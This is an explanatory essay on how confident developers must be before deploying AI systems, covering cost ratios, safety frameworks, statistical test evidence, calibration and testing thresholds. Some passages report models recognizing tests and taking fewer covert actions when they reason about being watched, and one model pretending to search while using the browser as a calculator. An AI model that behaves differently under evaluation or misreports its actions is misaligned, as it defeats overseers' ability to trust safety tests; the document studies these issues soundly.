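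People often find a range easier to give than a single number. *Three myths* recommends asking for the lowest and highest number of needless operations that would be reasonable for each cancer found. A cautious person might accept 99, which gives a threshold of 1%. For serious illnesses the threshold seldom exceeds 50%, because hardly anyone thinks a needless operation is worse than a missed case.

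The answer also depends on who is asked. Doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and *Three myths* gives priority to patients, who live with the result. A health service that counts only its own spending leaves out the wages patients lose while they are ill. For an AI system, the equivalent is to ask the people who would use it or suffer from its failures, as well as the engineers who built it.

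Regulators can also borrow a ratio from an industry whose record people already accept. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to work out how much benefit society requires for each death it tolerates in aviation, then applied the figure to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. Leaving them out would make R too high.

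### Choosing without an agreed ratio

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to look for a range of ratios over which one way of deciding is clearly better than another. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history.

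The data covered 1,891 first arrests. Judges who did not see the recommendation decided differently from it in about 30% of cases, usually more leniently. Showing judges the recommendation did not significantly improve their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether decisions based on the score alone would have been better or worse than the judges' decisions.

The researchers could not answer this directly from the trial, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. So they calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the data. They repeated the comparison, treating a needless cash bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

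When the outcome was a missed court date, judges alone were better than the score if a needless bail was at least 1.63 times as costly as a wrong release. When it was a new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. If release corresponds to deployment, judges alone were better when R was below about 0.6 for missed court dates and below about 2.9 for violent crime. For larger values of R, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio in the range. Using the score would have led to many more needless bails, and the trial could not establish whether it would have prevented more wrong releases.

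If violent crime is their concern, two people can therefore both prefer the judges even if one thinks a wrong release is half as bad as setting bail needlessly and the other thinks it is twice as bad. But many people would say that releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime is ten times as bad, and the trial doesn't show whether they should prefer the judges. The results are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled.

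Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they count a release as wrong whenever the person goes on to offend, even if the person would also have offended after paying bail. Such a release has zero regret, because the crime happens under either decision. Excluding these cases would require stronger assumptions about how people behave under each decision.

### When the developer's ratio differs from society's

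A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will use a different ratio from the one for society as a whole. Suppose a wrong deployment harms society 99 times as much as a wrong withholding, so that R is 99 and the threshold is 99%. If the developer would bear a tenth of the harm but receive all the benefit, its own R is 9.9 and its threshold is about 91%. If it would receive only half the benefit and users receive the rest, its R is 9.9/0.5 = 19.8 and its threshold is about 95%.

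| Share of the harm the developer bears | Share of the benefit it receives | Its own R | Its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 99 | 99% |
| 1/10 | All | 9.9 | 91% |
| 1/10 | 1/2 | 19.8 | 95% |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 99 | 99% |
| 1/10 | 1/20 | 198 | 99.5% |

The developer's ratio is society's ratio multiplied by the developer's share of the harm and divided by its share of the benefit. If the two shares are equal, the developer's interests favor the same decision as society's, even if both shares are small. A liability law would therefore need to make a developer that receives half the benefit pay for only half the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability does less to correct the ratio when the possible harm is very large.

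Suppose a system has a 97% chance of being safe. For society, deploying it has an expected cost of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, and withholding it has an expected cost of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. For the developer that bears a tenth of the harm and receives half the benefit, the expected costs are 0.297 and 0.485. The developer deploys and gains about 0.19 on average compared with withholding, while society as a whole loses 2.

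The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. A developer that receives little of the benefit will hold back systems society would be better off with. Lehner and Yeo's clinic is in this position because it takes the blame for the AI's errors, while most of the gain goes to patients who never learn that the AI helped them.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, since they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on people outside the company. But regulators have private interests too. An official who gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products will give too much weight to the cost of wrongly deploying a system, relative to the cost of wrongly withholding it.

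### Several developers and the unilateralist's curse

If several developers could each release a similar system, any one of them could cause the harm. Suppose five companies agree that a system has a 93% chance of being safe, but their thresholds for deploying it are 91%, 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.5% because their shares of the harm and benefit differ. The first company deploys, and the other four can't prevent the harm by holding back.

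The same thing can happen when every developer wants what is best for society. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each developer judges the system's safety with some error, and the developer with the most optimistic error is the most likely to deploy it. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Each would need an error rate of about 0.5% to bring that chance down to 5%.

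A developer can partly escape the curse by asking why the others are holding back. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each developer's test passes 90% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. If a system passes one developer's test, that result alone justifies about 95% confidence that it is safe. But suppose the system also failed equally good, independent tests by two other developers. About 9 in 1,000 safe systems would get these three results, compared with about 45 in 1,000 unsafe ones, so the chance that the system is safe is only about 17%.

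Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by sharing their evidence or taking a vote. Giving each developer a veto would overcorrect, since the most pessimistic would then decide for everyone. If the developers all use the same tests, they will tend to make the same errors, which weakens the curse but also means they learn less from one another.

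Competition also affects the baseline. Until 2026, Anthropic committed itself to safety measures whatever its rivals did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it dropped this commitment because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Koessler and colleagues had warned that such reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

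It is also easy to apply this argument to only one of the two costs. Suppose R is 99 and a rival has an 80% chance of releasing an equivalent system anyway. Holding back then prevents only a fifth of the expected harm, which reduces the cost of wrongly deploying from 99 to 19.8. A company that adjusts only this cost will lower its threshold from 99% to about 95%. But the rival's system would provide the benefits too, so the cost of wrongly withholding also falls, from 1 to 0.2, and R is still 99. Competition justifies a lower threshold only if rivals' systems would reproduce a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, as they might if their safeguards were worse.

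### Risk tolerances in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage the most severe risks. If a framework stated the highest acceptable chance of releasing an unsafe system, readers could calculate a cost ratio from it. A limit of 1 in 1,000, for example, would imply an R of 999.

When Koessler and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest they found was a promise by Google to proceed only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they considered very vague. Companies had instead defined capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability that would call for extra safety measures. These are easier to test for than risk, but they do not show how much risk a company accepts. Koessler and colleagues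 advised companies to choose an acceptable level of risk first and use it to help set the capability thresholds. Choosing that level would involve value judgments, they wrote, including how to balance false negatives against false positives.

At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none combined a severity with a probability. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

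Some of the frameworks did specify how severe a harm they meant. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Without a probability, these figures are compatible with any ratio between the costs of the two errors.

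Adding a probability would expose the company's reasoning to criticism. If a company said it would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the formula would imply that it valued a safe release at only about $1 million ($1 billion divided by 999). A leading model is worth far more than that, so critics could ask whether the company expected far more than $1 billion in damage or had left out the benefits.

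Anthropic has since moved closer to weighing the two costs against each other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safety measures in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still aimed to keep risks "below acceptable levels", a standard that does not mention benefits. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish regular risk reports explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This is the right comparison, but Anthropic does not have to express it as a ratio.

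Anthropic (2026) described the new reports as quantifying the risk across its deployed models. But the section headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use words instead of numbers, describing the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely". If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, a company that deploys anyway is treating wrongly deploying a model as at most 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. If it means 0.1%, the ratio could be as high as 999.

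OpenAI's wording is similarly open to interpretation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but a critic complained in a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it was still very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### Can experts set the cutoff without a value judgment?

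Philosophers of science were arguing about who should choose such cutoffs long before AI companies had to choose them. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with certainty. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, concluding that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require more evidence than concluding that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgments.

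Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept it, and let others decide what to do about it. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis matters to many decisions with different stakes. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus, but no single probability cutoff suits both decisions.

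Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and so must still have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey's side can answer that being 97% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. If assigning a probability always required accepting a further hypothesis about it, nobody could finish assigning one.

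Jeffrey's division of labor has practical advantages for AI systems. If an evaluator reports a 97% chance that a system is safe, a company with a 95% threshold and a hospital with a 99% threshold can both use that number to decide whether to deploy it. An evaluator who reports only that the system passed has chosen a ratio of error costs for both of them, possibly without realizing it. *Three myths* recommends a similar separation in medicine, between validating a risk model and choosing a threshold.

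But value judgments can also affect the probability itself. In a 2000 article, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumors. Someone has to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and counting them as tumors makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely.

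AI evaluators face the same choice when an agent does something its user may not have wanted. Suppose that in 1,000 test runs an agent clearly exceeds its instructions 4 times and arguably does so another 16 times. Its failure rate is 0.4% or 2%, depending on whether the evaluator counts the doubtful cases as failures. The evaluator can report both figures and leave the choice to whoever sets the threshold. But evaluators make too many such choices to report every alternative, so their own values will still affect the probability they report, even when someone else sets the threshold.

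## How much test evidence a threshold demands

A confidence threshold applies to how confident the decision-maker is after seeing the test results. Developers often present those results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, such arguments usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The decision-maker still has to judge how likely the claim is to be true, which depends on how likely it seemed before the test and how much the results should change that estimate.

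### From confidence to evidence

Prior odds are the odds that a system is unsafe before the test, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds that a system is unsafe unchanged, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety. The test in the first section passed 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, a pass changes the odds from 1:4 to 1:36, which matches the 2 unsafe and 72 safe systems that passed.

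Someone who minimizes expected cost should deploy when the posterior odds are at most 1/R. The test result must therefore satisfy

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(R × prior odds).

Bandana Kaur derives this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using L for the cost ratio instead of R.

### Counting clean prompts

Kaur applies the rule to a common kind of safety test, in which evaluators send a model a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful outputs. An unsafe model responds harmfully to a share p of the prompts, and an acceptable one to half that share. If the test is clean, meaning that none of the n prompts produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

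((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

When p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, which lowers them by about half a percent. Suppose the prior odds are even and R is 100, which makes the threshold about 99%. The likelihood ratio must then be 1/100 or less, which requires 915 clean prompts.

| Harm rate if the system is unsafe | Clean prompts needed, prior odds 1:1 | Clean prompts needed, prior odds 1:10 | Confidence after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% |
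|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 458 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,602 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,049 | 51% |

The last column uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The eight test suites Kaur reviewed contain 250 to 2,100 prompts, so the largest is big enough for the first row but none is big enough for the second.

The number of prompts needed is roughly 2/p times the natural logarithm of R × prior odds, where p is how often an unsafe system would misbehave and R is the cost ratio. Making the harm ten times rarer therefore multiplies the number of prompts by ten, but making R ten times larger only adds to it. With p at 1% and even prior odds, raising R from 100 to 1,000 increases the number from 915 to 1,372. Two people who disagree about R by a factor of ten may still agree on roughly how long the test should be, as long as they agree on p.

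A harmful output doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, because an unsafe system is twice as likely as an acceptable one to produce it. A test with one harmful output can still lower those odds overall. If p is 1%, an unsafe system would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one divides the odds by about 7. If p is 0.1%, the same result raises the odds by about half.

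Requiring a test with no failures would also lead developers to wrongly withhold many acceptable systems. An acceptable system with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of passing 915 prompts without a failure. A developer can reach the same confidence by allowing some failures in a longer test. For example, in 3,000 prompts an acceptable system would produce 15 failures on average, and an unsafe one would produce 30. If the test produces 15 failures, the likelihood ratio is just under 1/100.

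For very rare harms, a test that better distinguishes safe from unsafe systems is more useful than a longer list of prompts. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so three independent failures are enough when R is 100 and the prior odds are even. If a campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 2/3, and 12 independent failures are needed.

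These success rates are invented. To estimate the first one, evaluators have to run the campaign on a model they already know is unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Evaluators also have to count an expert's hundred prompts as one trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

### Where the prior odds come from

With prior odds of 1 to 10, the developer is 91% confident before testing that the system is safe, and needs half as many clean prompts. With prior odds of 1 to 100, R × prior odds is 1 and the developer can deploy without testing. A developer who wants to deploy could therefore choose prior odds that make the test easy to pass. Kaur recommends publishing the prior odds and the cost ratio along with the test result, so that others can repeat the calculation with their own values.

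Prior odds can come from the record of similar systems. If 2 of a developer's last 22 models proved unsafe, the odds that the next one is unsafe might be about 1 to 10, provided it resembles them. Designers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because showing that fatal crashes are rare can take an impractical amount of driving. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), strong prior confidence can reduce the failure-free driving needed to a feasible amount, but the tests must use the same version of the software. A developer who retrains a model after testing it needs some other reason to think the old results still apply.

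When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion is "seriously sensitive" to the prior, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The paper describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only beliefs they can justify and then uses the least favorable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000, has no further opinion about the rate, and wants to show that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favorable prior puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, because an unsafe system with a rate just above the limit is the most likely to pass. When R is 100, the assessor needs about 2,700 clean prompts. That is still more than any suite Kaur reviewed contains, but the assessor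 no longer has to defend a precise prior.

### What zero failures prove

A clean test also gives an upper bound on the harm rate, without any prior. If the true rate were u, a test of 520 prompts would come out clean with probability (1 − u)^520. That probability is 5% when u is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, so statisticians call 0.57% the upper 95% confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%. Drug companies use this "rule of three" to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

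The 95% confidence in the 0.57% bound means that a system with a harm rate above the bound would fail the test at least 95% of the time. Reading it as a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 0.57%, and comparing that chance with a 95% threshold, is an error listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics. Like a false positive rate, the 95% does not measure what share of the systems that pass are unsafe.

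Suppose 990 of 1,000 systems have a harm rate of 0.6% and the other 10 are almost harmless. About 43 of the 990 will get through 520 prompts without a failure, along with the other 10. Of these 53 systems, 81% have harm rates above the bound.

Converting the bound into a probability requires a prior. A prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives almost exactly 95%, but it also assumes that, before the test, there was an even chance that the model would respond harmfully to more than half of all prompts. Few evaluators would believe that of a model they were considering releasing.

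People with statistical training often make the same mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% recognized that all six were false, and experienced participants did no better. A board or regulator is therefore likely to misunderstand a developer's "95% confidence bound".

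The bound also covers only harms that the evaluators know how to recognize. They can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If four kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has roughly a 4 in 1,000 chance of producing a new kind. But an ordinary upper bound on this chance is valid only if the developer decides in advance how long to test. A developer who checks after every batch and stops at the first reassuring figure will be wrong more often than the bound implies.

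*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how often new kinds of failure will occur, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than the ordinary bound. It does not limit how much damage those failures will do, so the developer still has to guess that.

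### Related prompts and unrealistic prompts

The figure of 915 prompts is correct only if each prompt is an independent trial. Evaluators often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 915 prompts provide as much evidence as about 480 independent ones, and the developer needs about 1,740. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the developer needs about 3,100.

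Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of the prompts were dangerous, but not how often a dangerous prompt would produce a harmful answer.

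Test prompts may also differ from what real users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A clean result on such prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in ordinary use unless the developer has some reason to think the harm rates in testing and in use are related. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

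Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the frequency of a prohibited kind of content later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty.

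Real conversations are less useful for finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Models that recognize a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of each type of traditional test as a test, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a question looked like part of an exam. The study's simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones.

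Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts. Shown one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

Recognizing a test makes its results misleading only if the model also behaves differently than it would in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls this difference the evaluation differential. There is some evidence that it exists. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and in which removing that reasoning could increase covert actions.

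Even a small chance of such behavior limits how much confidence any number of clean prompts can justify. Suppose 5% of unsafe systems recognize every test and behave perfectly throughout. An unsafe system then has at least a 5% chance of producing a clean result, however long the test, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.05. With even prior odds, a clean test cannot justify deployment if R is above 20, which corresponds to a threshold of about 95%. To deploy when R is 100, the developer would need to believe that fewer than 1% of unsafe systems behave this way, or have evidence that does not depend on the model's behavior in tests.

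### The harm an acceptable system does

In Kaur's calculation, an acceptable system still produces harmful outputs, at half the rate of an unsafe one. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). If "unsafe" means one harmful output in 10,000, an acceptable system that answers 10 million similar queries a day would average 500 harmful outputs a day.

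The cost ratio should include this harm. Suppose a system will answer a million queries and each harmful output costs $100. With p at 1%, an unsafe system does $1 million of damage and an acceptable one does $500,000. If either system provides $600,000 of benefits, deploying the acceptable one gains $100,000 and deploying the unsafe one loses $400,000. The cost ratio R is therefore 4, and the threshold is 80%.

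For R to reach 100 in this example, the benefits would have to be about $505,000, which would make even an acceptable system barely worth deploying. A ratio that high is hard to reconcile with harm rates that differ only by a factor of two, unless the damage grows much faster than the number of harmful outputs. It is more plausible when an unsafe system's harms would be far worse than an acceptable system's, as well as more frequent.

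The evidence needed also depends on the harm rate the developer considers acceptable. Lowering that rate from half the unsafe system's rate to a tenth would reduce the number of clean prompts needed from 915 to 509. Some systems have rates between the acceptable and unsafe ones, so a more complete analysis would assign a probability to every possible rate and calculate the expected cost at each.

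### When stated confidence is wrong

A developer who relies on an overconfident evaluator acts on a lower cost ratio than intended, as in the earlier example of a release record. Suppose R is 19, but only 85% of the systems that the evaluator rates at 95% are safe, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. A developer who deploys one of them is acting as if R were at most 5.7. At the true ratio of 19, measured in units of the cost of wrongly withholding, deploying has an expected cost of 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 and withholding has an expected cost of 0.85.

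If 85% is the average for all systems rated 95% or higher, the error may be even larger, because systems right at the cutoff are probably safe less than 85% of the time.

Gaps this large also appear in the confidence that AI models state about their own answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer questions about a collection of financial documents and rate their confidence. When GPT-5.6-sol had to search the full collection and gave a confidence of at least 90%, its stated confidence averaged 98%, but only 81% of its answers were right. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the figures were 94% and 89%. The benchmark has only 41 questions, and the true gaps may be smaller because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong for how they were written.

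The gap was wider on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 that remained after checking, it estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and solved 9, or 10%. Models can be underconfident on easy tasks. On one set of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), their average reported confidence was 80.5%, but they were right 92% of the time.

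| Model and task | Stated confidence | Share correct | R implied by the stated figure | R implied by the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, financial documents | 98.4% | 81.4% | 62 | 4.4 |
| Fable 5, financial documents | 93.5% | 88.9% | 14 | 8 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the eight problems it rated at 80–89% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Several models, easy questions | 80.5% | 92.0% | 4.1 | 11.5 |

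Overconfidence lowers the ratio the developer is really using and leads to more wrong deployments. Underconfidence raises it and leads to more wrong withholdings.

Replacing the model with a person may not help much. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions, scoring each by the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result. The best two models scored 0.103 and the volunteer scored 0.105 (lower is better). Five models did worse than 0.188, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

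These studies are about answers to questions. Williams and colleagues came closer to a deployment decision by comparing their forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with what happened after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. For that model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model, although they did better on most of the kinds that changed substantially.

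An error in the forecast rate of harmful outputs can also make the cost ratio, R, wrong. If a developer calculates that R is 19 but harmful outputs are five times as common as expected, the damage may be five times as large. R would then be about 95, which would raise the threshold from 95% to 99%.

If evaluators have a record of a model's past results, they can correct its stated confidence before applying a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 separate questions to rescale models' confidence so that it matched their accuracy more closely. Rescaling doesn't change how a model ranks its answers by confidence, so it helps most when the model already tends to be more confident in its correct answers. Sol Ultra's ratings were far too high, but their ranking was fairly good, since a problem it solved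 had a higher rating than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time.

Rescaling may also show that the evidence is too weak for the decision. If only 85% of systems with the evaluator's highest rating are safe, that rating is not enough to meet a 95% threshold, and the developer needs a better test.

For the most serious risks, evaluators may have no track record to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can check forecasters' calibration on an event that happens only once and has not happened yet. Forecasters who do well on short-term, precisely worded questions may still do badly on distant and vague ones. An evaluator's record with common failures is therefore weak evidence that their 99.9% confidence about a catastrophe should be taken literally.

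## When testing further or waiting is possible

A developer that is not confident enough to deploy a system can run another test, wait for more information, or release the system to a few users first. Each option has a drawback, and each changes how confident the developer needs to be before deploying.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* that a doctor who can order a test before deciding needs two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. A developer can use the same rule to decide whether to withhold an AI system, deploy it without further testing, or test it further.

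Suppose the cost ratio R is 19, so the confidence threshold without a test is 95%, and the developer is 90% confident that the system is safe. The developer can run a test that passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Running the test costs 0.1, where 1 is the cost of one wrong withholding.

As calculated earlier, withholding such a system has an expected cost of 0.9 and deploying it 1.9. If the developer tests first and deploys only after a pass, it can still make either mistake. Withholding a safe system that fails the test adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the expected cost, and deploying an unsafe one that passes adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 19 = 0.19. The total is 0.28, or 0.38 with the cost of the test, which is less than half the expected cost of withholding.

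The test reduces the expected cost of a mistake from 0.9 to 0.28, so it is worth running if its own cost is no more than 0.62. A perfect test would prevent every mistake and so would be worth 0.9, which is the most that any evidence about this system can be worth.

To find the two thresholds, let s be the share of safe systems that pass, f the share of unsafe systems that pass, and c the cost of the test. Testing first then has an expected cost of

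(1 − s)p + fR(1 − p) + c.

The lower threshold is the value of p at which this equals p, the cost of withholding. The upper threshold is the value at which it equals R(1 − p), the cost of deploying. Solving for p gives

lower threshold = (fR + c)/(fR + s)

upper threshold = ((1 − f)R − c)/((1 − f)R + 1 − s).

In the example these are 2.0/2.8, or about 71%, and 17/17.2, or about 99%.

| Chance that the system is safe | Cost of withholding | Cost of deploying | Cost of testing first | Best action |
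|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 7.60 | 0.92 | Withhold |
| 80% | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.56 | Test |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.38 | Test |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Test |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.24 | Test |
| 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 | Deploy |

Having a test available makes the developer more lenient with some systems and stricter with others. The developer would otherwise reject a system with an 80% chance of being safe and deploy one with a 98% chance, but now it tests both and deploys only those that pass.

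### When a test is not worth running

Even if the test were free, the developer should use it only when between about 68% and 99.4% confident that the system is safe, because outside that range no result would change the decision. At 60%, a pass would raise confidence to 93%, which is still too low to deploy. At 99.5%, a fail would lower it to about 96%, which is still high enough.

The testing zone shrinks as the test becomes more expensive or less informative:

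| Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Cost of the test | Testing zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 67.9% to 99.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1 | 71.4% to 98.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 85.7% to 96.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.1 | 84.8% to 98.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.1 | 90.6% to 97.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1 | 93.9% to 95.8% |

As the cost of the test rises, the range of confidence levels where it is worth running narrows toward 95%, where the test is worth the most. At 95%, deploying and withholding without a test both have an expected cost of 0.95. The test reduces this to 0.19, so it is worth running if it costs less than 0.76. If it costs more, the developer should never test and should use the single threshold of 95%.

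A developer may also want to test twice. If a system has a 90% chance of being safe before the first test and passes, that chance rises to 98.78%, just below the upper threshold of 98.84%. A second test at the same price is therefore barely worthwhile, and only if its errors are independent of the first test's.

A good test can make it reasonable to consider a system that seems unlikely to help. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studied a correction to software that searches medical records. The correction improves the search in some settings and makes it worse in others. In the main analysis, a hospital that cannot test the correction should adopt it only if it is at least 50% likely to help. If the hospital can screen the correction on local records, the probability required before screening falls to 21% with screening under one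 condition and 7% with screening under six.

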